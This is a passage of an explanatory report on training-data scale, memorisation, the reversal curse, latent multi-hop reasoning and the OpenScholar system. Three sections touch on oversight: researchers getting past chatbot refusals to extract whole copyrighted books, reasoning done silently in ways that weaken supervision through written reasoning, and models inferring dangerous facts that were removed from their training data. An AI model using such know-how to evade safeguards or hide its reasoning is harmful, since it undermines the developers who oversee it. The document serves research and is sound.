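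Google counted every edition separately, and the hardcover and paperback of the same text as two books, so the number of different texts is smaller. Weinberger (2010), in *How many books*, doubted that anyone could pin the number down, because every definition of a book is arbitrary. For estimating how much there is to read, a rough figure is enough. At 100,000 tokens each, 130 million books come to 13 trillion tokens, or just under 10 trillion words. Compare that with someone who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute for 60 years:

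2 × 60 × 250 × 365 × 60 ≈ 660 million words

That person would need about 15,000 lifetimes to read all the books. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) gives a higher total of 21 trillion tokens, because it assumes slightly longer books and adds those published since 2010, including self-published ones.

The web is much larger. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of public text written by people are available for training, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024, *Will we run out of data?*). The researchers started from Google's search index, which they took to cover about 250 billion pages with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At roughly four bytes per token, their model gave a total of about 510 trillion tokens.

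Villalobos and colleagues then judged that only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on once duplicates are removed, which leaves between 50 and 200 trillion tokens. They raised this estimate because developers can train on the same text several times and still benefit, so the figure of 300 trillion counts some text more than once. They estimated that the whole web, including pages that search engines don't index, contained 3,100 trillion tokens.

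### How much text developers use

Developers who let others download their models often state how many tokens they trained on.

| Model | Developer | Year | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Meta | 2023 | 2 trillion |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | 2024 | 18 trillion |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 2026 | 8.2 trillion |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 2026 | 12.5 trillion |
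| Beam | Reflection | 2026 | 23.8 trillion |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion |

The figure for Llama 2 comes from Meta's paper *Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023). Those for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 come from *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), and the one for GLM-5 comes from Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*. The others come from the developers' reports: *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026), *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Our imaginary reader would need almost 38,000 lifetimes to read DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens.

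These totals overstate how much human writing the models have read. Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens include repeats, and the collection they were drawn from has 13.7 trillion unique tokens. Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* notes that the 15 trillion tokens used for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, include images as well as text. Some of the text also comes from other language models. SK Telecom, for example, used stronger models to write training text for A.X K2.

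K2-Horizon's training data is public, so anyone can check what it contains. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), web pages and question-and-answer text make up about a quarter of the roughly 21 terabytes. Most of the rest is worked solutions, rewritten texts, and exercises in coding and planning, and models presumably generated much of it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the size of the training sets behind their leading models. Villalobos and colleagues found that the largest training sets had grown by a factor of about 2.4 each year, and they took 10 trillion tokens as a typical size for the largest sets in 2024. At that rate, the largest sets would have reached nearly 60 trillion tokens by 2026. DeepSeek's 33 trillion is well below that, but the companies that do not publish their figures may have used more.

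### What the Anthropic lawsuit revealed about books

A lawsuit has shown how one of these companies, Anthropic, obtained its books. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued it in 2024 for copying their work. The facts below come from the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) by the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

Anthropic first downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. Many were duplicates; the collection had five copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*, for example. Even seven million different books would have been only about 5% of Google's count.

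In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and asked him to obtain "all the books in the world". His team bought millions of printed books, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

Anthropic trained its models on only part of what it had collected. Its engineers picked the books they thought most useful and tested the effect of using more, fewer or different books. For two of its models, they chose two different sets of the scanned books, each a fraction of the total. Anthropic gave the plaintiffs a spreadsheet showing what went into various models but later took it back, so Judge William Alsup's order doesn't state how many books any model was trained on. Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning the ones Anthropic had bought, but that Anthropic had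 no right to stock its library with pirated copies.

Libraries have also released collections. In 2025 Harvard published *Institutional Books 1.0*, which has about 983,000 scanned, out-of-copyright volumes and 242 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the number of books Google counted. The volumes average almost 250,000 tokens, so the 100,000 assumed above may be too low for old library books. If every book were that long, all the books in the world would come to about 32 trillion tokens, roughly the size of DeepSeek's training set.

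### Text that a model sees many times, once or never

Before training, developers filter out pages they consider worthless and remove some duplicates, but many copies of popular texts remain. FineWeb, a public collection of 15 trillion tokens of English web text, would shrink to 3 or 4 trillion without its duplicates, according to Educating Silicon. The team that built it left them in because models trained on the fully deduplicated version did worse. A model may therefore be trained on a widely copied article in FineWeb dozens of times and an obscure one just once.

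Developers also decide how often to use each kind of text. In training, Beam went through the English web text 1.51 times on average but the web text in other languages only 0.71 times, so it missed at least 29% of the web text that Reflection had collected in other languages. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists every source its developers considered, including some they left out altogether.

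Developers remove some details from the documents they keep. SK Telecom's software replaces email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders, so the model's training text shows that a page gave a phone number but not the number itself.

Many developers start from the same public collections of text, so their models may have the same gaps. About 70% of Motif 3's training text comes from one collection, Nemotron. Agreement among several models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among several people who have read different things.

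### What isn't in the training data

Educating Silicon also estimated how much text exists outside the web. The last column of the table compares its figures with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens.

| Kind of text | Estimated tokens | Compared with DeepSeek's training set |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 1 trillion | 3% |
| US federal court documents | 2.7 trillion | 8% |
| All books | 21 trillion | 64% |
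| Facebook posts | 140 trillion | 4 times |
| Stored instant messages | 650 trillion | 20 times |
| Stored email | 1,200 trillion | 36 times |
| Everything people say and write in one day | 150 trillion | 4.5 times |

These are rough estimates. The email figure, for example, depends on guesses about how much email is spam and how long the average message is. Even if the private totals were ten times too high, the true totals would still exceed DeepSeek's training set.

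Some of the missing text is public in principle. The US federal courts charge ten cents a page for their documents, so downloading them all would cost around a billion dollars. A German project has collected all of the country's publicly available court decisions, which it estimates are only 1% of the total. Many academic papers are behind paywalls, and developers have to convert most papers from PDF, which can scramble tables and formulas.

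Google had scanned about 40 million books by 2019, less than a third of the number it had counted. The inventory has no entry for handwritten archives, such as letters, parish registers, ships' logs and account books. Nobody has typed out most of these, and a photograph of a page is of little use for training until a person or a program transcribes it. Language is another obstacle. Less than half of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that many developers start from, is in English, but only 8% of Llama 3's training text was classed as multilingual. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have very little writing online.

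Private messages are the largest body of text that models have not read. Villalobos and colleagues left them out of their estimate because using them would raise legal problems and because competing companies hold them. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* points out that almost all large models have relied on data from the public web, which is evidence against Elon Musk's claim that AI developers have exhausted all human data.

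Finally, people never write down much of what they know. An experienced mechanic may recognize a failing bearing by its sound but be unable to describe it. Other knowledge goes unwritten because everyone nearby already has it, like the facts that readers supply to understand the story about Mr. Thompson's wallet. A model can pick up some of this shared knowledge indirectly because writers constantly rely on it, but it has no such indirect evidence of a routine that only three people in one laboratory know.

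### Why a model can't keep everything

A trained model is a fixed set of numbers that takes up far less space than its training text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 130 terabytes of text at four bytes per token. Its 1.6 trillion numbers would fill 3.2 terabytes at two bytes each, and DeepSeek stores many of them in fewer bytes. The model is therefore at least 40 times smaller than the text. Ordinary compression software shrinks English text to perhaps a quarter of its size, so a model this small can't contain a complete copy.

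A model keeps many statistical traces of what it has read, which are strong for grammar and famous facts and weak for anything that appeared once. Because the model uses the same numbers for every passage, training on later text may undo the small change that a date in a local newspaper made to them.

DeepSeek's two V4 models show that how much a model knows depends on its size as well as on how much it has read. The smaller one, V4-Flash, has less than a fifth as many parameters as the larger but was trained on almost as much text, 32 trillion tokens. It scored lower on tests of knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its size, but did about as well on reasoning tasks when it had more time to work.

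### Getting whole books out of a model

A model that can't store everything may still store some texts almost perfectly. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues showed that Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta has published, could reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short opening passage.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried the same with four commercial systems. They gave each system the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more, sometimes hundreds of times. Two systems refused at first, and the researchers had to get round this. To rule out coincidence, they counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order.

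| System, tested August to September 2025 | Share of *Harry Potter* recovered | Longest matching passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words |

The table can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorized, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have memorized much more than 4%. All four models are now out of date.

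*Harry Potter* is also a special case, since many web pages quote it. Ahmed and colleagues tried thirteen books, most of which they had picked because Llama had memorized them, but recovered 10% or less in most of their experiments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. All the systems failed at the first step with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance novel, although the researchers had found it in the same widely used pirate collection as the others. The systems also failed with a novel published in July 2025, after their training had ended, which suggests that the method detects memorized text rather than plausible inventions.

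In the Anthropic case, Judge Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that each model had memorized, almost word for word, the books it was trained on. The experiments support this for a few very famous books but don't settle whether it's true of most of the others, because failing to extract a passage doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorized it.

A model can also remember a story without its wording. When Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, they recovered no matching passage, but the model produced a scene with the right characters, in which a pale figure steps out from the trees, as in the book. It had lost the exact wording, which Kintsch calls the surface code, and kept some of what the text was about, as human readers usually do. But a reader can't tell from GPT-4.1's version which details come from the book and which it made up.

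### How often a fact has to appear

For most uses, recalling facts matters more than reciting novels. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each of thousands of trivia questions. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about a quarter of the questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than half when there were around ten thousand. To test whether facts that appear often are simply easier, the researchers retrained a smaller model without some of the relevant documents, and it did worse on the questions those documents had covered.

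Experiments with invented facts allow a more exact count, because the facts appear only in the training text the researchers supply. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained small models on made-up biographies. The models stored about two bits of information per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only about half as much when each appeared 100 times. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes small models trained on 60 million tokens of text for about 650 passes. The researchers wanted to be certain that the models had memorized everything, so 650 is more than the minimum.

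By comparison, Beam was trained on the average English web page in its collection one and a half times. It is therefore unlikely to retain a fact from a single page unless other pages repeat it. Repeating the fact in different words probably helps too, since it gives the model more than one way to retrieve it.

Larger and newer models remember more rare facts, though still far from all of them. SimpleQA Verified tests what a model remembers with short factual questions that each have one correct answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 57.9% correctly and Google's Gemini 75.6%, according to Trilogy AI's *The Gap Closes Again*. Both models can use any fact they recall in further reasoning, but combining two remembered facts is harder than recalling either one.

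### Has a model read "everything ever written"?

Russell's phrase isn't literally true of any model with a published training set. The largest such set is about a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate of usable public text and about 1% of its estimate for the whole web. It's even smaller compared with private messages, and nobody has measured how much handwriting archives hold.

But most of the unread text, such as emails about meeting times, would be little help with the real-world decisions that Russell had in mind. The research literature would be much more useful for choosing a cancer treatment, for example, and it is surprisingly small. All the academic papers ever published come to about a trillion tokens, so DeepSeek could have put them all through its model 33 times with the same total amount of training. Russell was right that reading speed would not be the obstacle. The main obstacles to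 reading every paper are paywalls, copyright and poor scans.

A model trained on every paper would probably not remember a result that appeared in only one. It might have read the only study linking a drug to a rare side effect and still be unable to name the drug. To use that study reliably, the system would have to find the paper again and put it in the context window.

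## Joining facts learned in training without looking anything up

Suppose a model learned from one training document who performed a song, and from another whom that singer married. It might then be able to say whom the song's performer married, with neither document in its context window. Machines would need to do this on a large scale to use everything they have read in the way Russell expected, because only a small part of it fits in a context window at once. Since 2023, researchers have tested this ability mostly on facts that the models could easily recall one at a time.

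### Facts that work in only one direction

A model can use some of the facts it has learned only in the order in which the text stated them. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 invent people, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, or trained it further, on short statements about these people. Some statements gave the name first, and others gave the description first. The researchers then tested the model in both directions, from name to description and from description to name.

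| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |

A model that could name Uriah Hawthorne as the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* could not say who Uriah Hawthorne was. The 50% score for descriptions is lower than the 96.7% for names partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a description from the set that put names first, it rated the right name no more probable than a random one, so it had not even partly learned the reverse.

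Berglund and colleagues tried models of several sizes, a larger training set and thirty different wordings of each fact. They also added other facts in both orders, so that the models could learn that such statements can be reversed. None of this helped the models reverse facts learned in training. But they easily reversed a statement when it was in the context window, so they were capable of the inference itself.

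The failure seems to result from how models are trained. Training on the sentence "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne" makes "Uriah Hawthorne" more probable after "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is", but it need not change what the model predicts after "Uriah Hawthorne is". *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also attributes the failure partly to the training objective.

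Questions about real people gave a similar result. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues asked it to name the children of those parents, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. This is weaker evidence than the test with invented composers, because outsiders don't know what GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals. However, Llama models without any such training were also much better at naming parents than children.

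Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, found that the problem persisted even after training on trillions of tokens. Their explanation was that text mentions a few things constantly and most things rarely, so a rare fact may never appear in the other order. To fix this, they trained models on every text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but the names intact. With the same total amount of training, these models did far better on reversed questions than models trained the usual way.

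Asking a model to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is no longer a useful test, because many pages about the experiment now name him. Training on rewritten text, as K2-Horizon's developers did, may also supply some facts in both orders. The problem is most likely to remain for facts that appeared on only one or two pages, which a model is also least likely to have retained.

### One question on its way through the network

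Joining two facts without writing down the intermediate step is called latent two-hop reasoning. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied it with unfinished sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to continue with "Yoko Ono" without first writing that John Lennon performed the song.

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, between 32 and 80 in the models Biran and colleagues tested. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token. The next layer updates that list with information from other tokens, through attention, and with knowledge stored in that layer during training. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones.

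To find out what a list of numbers represented, the researchers copied it into a different prompt. This prompt contained short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder, and they put the copied numbers in the placeholder's position. If the model went on to describe John Lennon, the numbers must have identified him. By repeating this at every layer, they could follow the question through the network:

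1. In the early layers, the numbers at the word "Imagine" come to identify John Lennon.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last word of the question.
3. In the later layers, the numbers at the last word come to identify Yoko Ono.

For questions that Llama 2 13B got right, the linking name first appeared at layer 8 of 40 on average, and the answer at layer 17. The method found the linking name in 49% of these cases and the answer in 71%.

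This order of events suggests why a model can fail even when it has learned both facts. Suppose the network stores Lennon's marriage in its lower layers but identifies Lennon only in a higher one. By then the computation has passed the layers that hold the marriage, and it can't return to them. In four of the six models, the linking name did appear later, on average, for questions that the model got wrong. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared at layer 12 for those questions and at layer 9 for the others.

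Biran and colleagues tested this explanation on questions that a model had failed although it had learned both facts. They copied the numbers from a later layer into an earlier one and let the network continue from there. They tried many pairs of layers, and for up to 66% of the failed questions, at least one pair produced the right answer. A user could not get that accuracy from the method, because it counts a question as a success if any pair worked. The result does indicate that the model often had the information it needed but used it in the wrong order.

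Writing out the reasoning is a simpler solution. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name is in the context window like any other text, and the network processes it from the bottom layer up.

Researchers at Anthropic found direct evidence that a larger model can carry out both steps internally. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity representing Texas. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", so it had used the state to find the capital. But the network also contained a direct association between Dallas and Austin, which could produce the answer without identifying the state first.

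The steps are less orderly for longer questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) applied the same kind of probe to questions with up to four hops. For three-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer was readable at the last word from about layer 5 on average, while the two linking names became readable there only at about layers 18 and 15. This pattern would be unexpected in a model that always worked through the chain in order. Llama 3 may reach some answers by association, as with Dallas and Austin, with the linking names becoming readable afterwards.

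### Practice at using a fact as the second step

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in a much simpler eight-layer network, trained from scratch on invented facts about symbols. The network learned all the single facts. The researchers also gave it two-hop questions with answers, as practice in joining some of these facts to others, and then tested it on new combinations.

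The network eventually answered new combinations of two facts perfectly if both had appeared in practice questions. It also improved considerably when only the fact needed for the second step had appeared in them. But when the second fact had only appeared by itself, accuracy stayed close to chance however long the network trained.

Applied to the Lennon question, their explanation is that the network can answer "Who is John Lennon's spouse?" by finding Yoko Ono in its lower layers, so the upper layers only have to turn that result into output. In the longer question, the lower layers find Lennon, and the upper layers must look up his spouse. They have never learned to do this, because the lower layers always found the spouse first.

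The remedy that worked best was to use the same layers twice. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, then passed the result through the whole network a second time. The network could then look up the same facts on either pass, and it could answer all the types of combination. Ordinary chat systems get a similar benefit whenever they write out an intermediate step. An eight-layer network trained on symbols may differ a good deal from a large language model, which was trained on many facts in many different roles.

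### Facts inserted into a trained model

A large model might answer correctly about Yoko Ono without joining two facts, because many pages mention her together with "Imagine". Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could still answer with the song's title or the word "performer" missing, but they could not search all of the model's training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing facts and fine-tuning models on them.

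For the main experiment, the researchers made 693 pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the pairs, the training text also included a two-hop question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written reasoning. The researchers held back the two-hop questions for the other 243 pairs to use as the test.

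Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts well and answered the test questions with good accuracy when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, all four scored no better than chance at joining the remaining facts, even after practice on 450 examples.

The wrong order of layers doesn't seem to be the only obstacle, because about half the pairs should then have worked by luck. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order on Llama 3 8B by training only its lower layers on the marriages and only a higher group of layers on the birthplaces, but it still couldn't answer. Training it to identify the spouse internally partway through the question failed too. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the network stores "Hay" in one form when it is the answer to a question, but that looking up where Hay was born requires another form. Zhang and colleagues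 later reached a similar explanation with their small network.

Other arrangements were more successful.

| Where the model got the two facts | Accuracy without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Both from fine-tuning, in separate documents | Chance level |
| Both from fine-tuning, in the same document | Above chance |
| Both from the prompt | Above chance |
| One from fine-tuning, one from its original training | About 20% |

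For the last row, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on invented facts, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked it who created her favourite language. The model must have learned earlier that Martin Odersky created Scala, but nobody had written about him in connection with this invented woman. Across 63 types of question, the model could state the inserted fact more than 99% of the time and the real-world fact about 65% of the time. It would have scored about 64% if it had joined the two facts whenever it could state both, but it did so in roughly a third of those cases.

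The result led Balesni and colleagues to moderate the claim they made in the first version of their paper, *The Two-Hop Curse* (November 2024). The later version concludes that models can join separately learned facts without writing anything, but do so unreliably. It doesn't explain why one well-established fact makes such a difference, but Zhang and colleagues' result offers a possible reason. Scala appeared in thousands of contexts during training, and the model probably had to use what it had learned about the language in the middle of many sentences, whereas Hay appeared only in answers to a few kinds of question.

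Models also join two facts more easily when both appear in the same document, but then someone has already put them together. Cross-source inference is most valuable when nobody has yet noticed that the facts are related, and silent reasoning worked worst in those cases.

### What newer models manage without writing

The strongest recent models do much better on real-world facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research used questions that combine facts nobody would normally mention together, such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death (86, so the answer is radon). The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

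| Correct answers without written reasoning | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 10% | about 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60% | 34% |

Gemini 3 Pro got these scores when Greenblatt let it count from 1 to 300 before answering, which gives the network more computation but no place to write down an intermediate answer such as Tesla's age. Without the counting, it scored 46% and 18%. On four-hop questions, no model did much better than guessing. Gemini 3 Pro already has successors, which may well do better.

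The ability appears to need a great deal of training. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) describes a test that requires no memory, because the facts are in the prompt. The prompt gives three people's birth years and states that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. The model must give the birth year of one of the second three. The best models in the study, which had eight billion parameters and had trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three years. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. In experiments by Balesni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on about fifteen times as much text, could join facts in a prompt.

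The order of facts also matters when they are in the model's context window. Meng and colleagues looked again at two-hop questions that Gemma 3 had answered correctly without being able to name the link. The score fell when they put the document containing the answer before the one naming the link. It also fell when they inserted other documents between the two, especially documents on a similar subject to the one naming the link.

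Special training can narrow the gap. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports a method that teaches a model to form intermediate results internally. On two-hop questions, the method was nearly as accurate as written reasoning and took less time, and in one version of the test it beat other silent methods by more than 20%. In that version, the model had seen the facts it needed during fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that the method works equally well on facts from ordinary training.

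The best models of 2026 don't show the complete failures seen in 2024, at least for well-known facts, but even Gemini 3 Pro missed two fifths of the two-hop questions. People who use such a system normally let it write out its steps, so its ability to combine facts silently matters more to researchers who want to supervise AI systems by reading their written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues pointed out that such supervision is more dependable if a model can't do much without writing.

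### City 50337

The experiments described so far involve two or three facts. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could draw a conclusion from thousands of documents, none of which revealed much alone. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on short statements of each city's distance and direction from other cities. One statement put City 50337 about 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, and another about 11,800 kilometres from Santiago.

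Each distance places the hidden city on a circle around a known city. Two circles normally cross at two points, and a third usually shows which is right. The researchers made this harder by altering each distance at random by up to 200 kilometres and leaving out known cities within 2,000 kilometres of the hidden one. They used 5,045 statements for each hidden city.

When asked which city the code stood for, the fine-tuned models named the right one 56% of the time on average. They could also use the city's identity to answer other questions. When asked which of five dishes is common in City 50337, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong dishes came from countries close to the right one. For Paris, one of the right answers was boeuf bourguignon. The training text had not mentioned France or food in connection with the code, and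 the models answered without writing out any reasoning.

The models did much worse when the hidden city was not famous. In early trials with Ankara, GPT-3.5 concluded that the city was Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French town. The researchers therefore chose five very large cities, so the 56% was measured under favourable conditions.

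Four other tasks gave mixed results.

| What each training example contained | What the model had to work out | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One input and output of an unnamed function | The function, such as x + 14 | Wrote correct code for most simple functions but struggled with more complex ones |
| One flip of a coin | How biased the coin was | Often detected the direction of the bias but couldn't tell biased coins from fair ones |
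| Three inputs and outputs of one of two functions, with no code name | Which two functions were in use | Better than guessing, but poor |
| Whether a sum of hidden values was odd or even | Each hidden value, 0 or 1 | Gave the right value an average probability of 80% |

The coin task shows that training can affect a model in ways its answers do not reveal. Half of the models had trained on coins that landed on one side 80% of the time, and the other half on coins that did so 70% of the time. When the researchers asked which percentage was correct, all the models favoured 80%, but those trained on the 80% coins favoured it more strongly. The researchers could use this difference to sort 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly. Telling such coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have accumulated information from many separate examples.

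GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. They did not test GPT-4 on the functions task because of the cost.

Surprisingly, GPT-3.5 could not identify any of the cities when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in its context window instead of training it on them, but they didn't let it write out any reasoning. A current system that can run code could calculate a city's position from a handful of distances.

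A model can identify a city from thousands of hints but can't join two plain facts about Russ and Hay. A likely reason is that identifying the city makes the training text easier to predict. A network that treats City 50337 as Paris can use everything it has learned about where Paris is to better predict every distance, so ordinary training pushes it towards that conclusion. Working out the birthplace of Russ's wife would not help it predict any of the separate statements about Russ or about Hay, so training on those statements doesn't push the network to do so.

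### Facts removed from the training data

Treutlein and colleagues were interested in whether removing dangerous information from a language model's training data would keep the model from helping someone make a biological weapon. Even if developers remove every page that states a fact, hints may remain elsewhere, for example in descriptions of standard laboratory procedures. A model that can identify Paris from distances alone might also reconstruct the missing fact from these hints. Its developers would find this hard to notice, because the fact would not appear anywhere in the data and the model could use it without ever writing it down.

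The experiment is better evidence that a model could infer a removed fact from scattered hints than that this is an immediate danger. Each hidden city was the subject of thousands of short statements, in a training set that contained nothing else. Hints about a dangerous procedure would be fewer and scattered among trillions of tokens on other subjects. A removed fact is also unlikely to be famous, so a model might settle on a better-known alternative that roughly fits the hints, as the failure with Ankara suggests.

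The researchers thought that 2024 models were unlikely to manage such inferences where safety was at stake, because those inferences would be much more complex than the ones they had tested. But they also noted that ordinary training data is far more varied than theirs, which might help. GPT-4's higher scores suggest that the ability may grow with model size, but OpenAI had not published enough about the two models to show that size was the cause.

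A system that searches and writes out its reasoning can find the laboratory descriptions when someone asks and work from them in its context window, so it doesn't have to combine the hints during training. Removing a fact from the training data therefore offers less protection, although the searches and written steps leave a record that someone could check.

### Why a question usually has to come first

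Training teaches a model to predict text, with no separate step that works out what follows from it. The model may still learn a conclusion that many documents depend on, as in the Paris example. But if a conclusion follows from two separate remarks and doesn't help predict either one, the model usually won't have drawn it before someone asks for it.

Trying every combination would also be impractical. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, and nearly all of them yield nothing useful. Developers can have a model write out useful conclusions and then train the next model on them, but the inference still depends on a prompt that brings the right facts together.

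Once someone has asked a question, written reasoning removes most of the difficulty of joining remembered facts, provided that the model can recall each of them. The direction of the question may still matter. In the earlier example of kale, calcium and osteoporosis, suppose that a model had learned each of the two facts from a single obscure page. Asked whether kale helps prevent osteoporosis, it could go from kale to calcium to osteoporosis, using both facts in the order it learned them. To answer which vegetables help prevent osteoporosis, it would have to use both facts backwards. The reversal curse suggests that it might then never think of kale, even though it could confirm the connection if a person proposed it.

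## Summarising a scientific field: OpenScholar

Retrieval avoids this problem of direction. A search for "calcium" can find the page about kale whether the question began with kale or with osteoporosis, and it can find a result that only one paper reported. OpenScholar, a system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), uses retrieval to answer researchers' questions about the scientific literature, writing several paragraphs that cite papers for their claims. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) described the system in a preprint, *OpenScholar*, and *Nature* published the final version in February 2026.

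### How OpenScholar answers a question

The system searches 45 million open-access papers. Its developers cut them into blocks of 250 words and attached the paper's title to each block, which produced 234 million passages. Asai and colleagues put the basic task in one line:

y, C = G(x, R(x, D))

Here x is the question, D is the collection of passages, R is the search that selects passages from D, and G is the language model that writes the answer y with its citations C.

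One of their test questions came from physics and asked how to cool the motion of a levitated nanoparticle. Physicists can use laser light to hold up a particle far smaller than a grain of dust. The particle jitters, and they have to slow it almost to a standstill before they can study quantum effects in it. OpenScholar handles such a question in six steps:

1. **Search.** A small network has already turned every passage into a list of numbers, much as Talk to Books did with sentences. It does the same with the question and returns the 100 closest passages. A language model also writes keywords, which might include "feedback cooling" here, and looks them up in Ai2's search engine for papers. A web search adds up to ten results from academic sites.
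2. **Ranking.** A second network reads the question and each passage together and rates the passage's relevance. The ranking also favours papers that others cite often and allows at most three passages from any one paper. The top ten go into the context window.
3. **Draft.** The language model writes an answer and marks which passage supports each claim.
4. **Criticism.** The same model writes up to three suggestions for improving the draft. If the draft covered only cooling with an optical cavity, for example, one suggestion might be to add methods that use feedback. When something is missing, the model also writes a new search query.
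5. **Revision.** The model rewrites the answer for each suggestion in turn, using any new passages.
6. **Citation check.** The model looks for claims that need a source but lack one, and adds citations from the passages it has.

On the physics question, OpenScholar with GPT-4o as its language model described at least four ways of cooling the particle, while a human expert described three. A second expert compared the two answers and preferred OpenScholar's because it was more detailed, but thought its citations were poorly chosen. Some were to theoretical papers, although the text was about experimental techniques, and some were not to the papers that best represent the field.

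Asai and colleagues also built a cheaper version around an open model with eight billion parameters. They trained it partly on answers, criticisms and revisions that a larger model produced by following the same steps. When the larger model compared its own first drafts with its final answers, it rated the first draft higher about 20% of the time, because the revisions had changed too much or added repetition.

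### ScholarQABench and how it marks answers

To test the system, Asai and colleagues built ScholarQABench, whose 2,967 new questions come from researchers who had or were working towards PhDs. The questions cover computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience, and most need several papers to answer. Of these, 2,759 have no model answer, so a program can check only an answer's citations.

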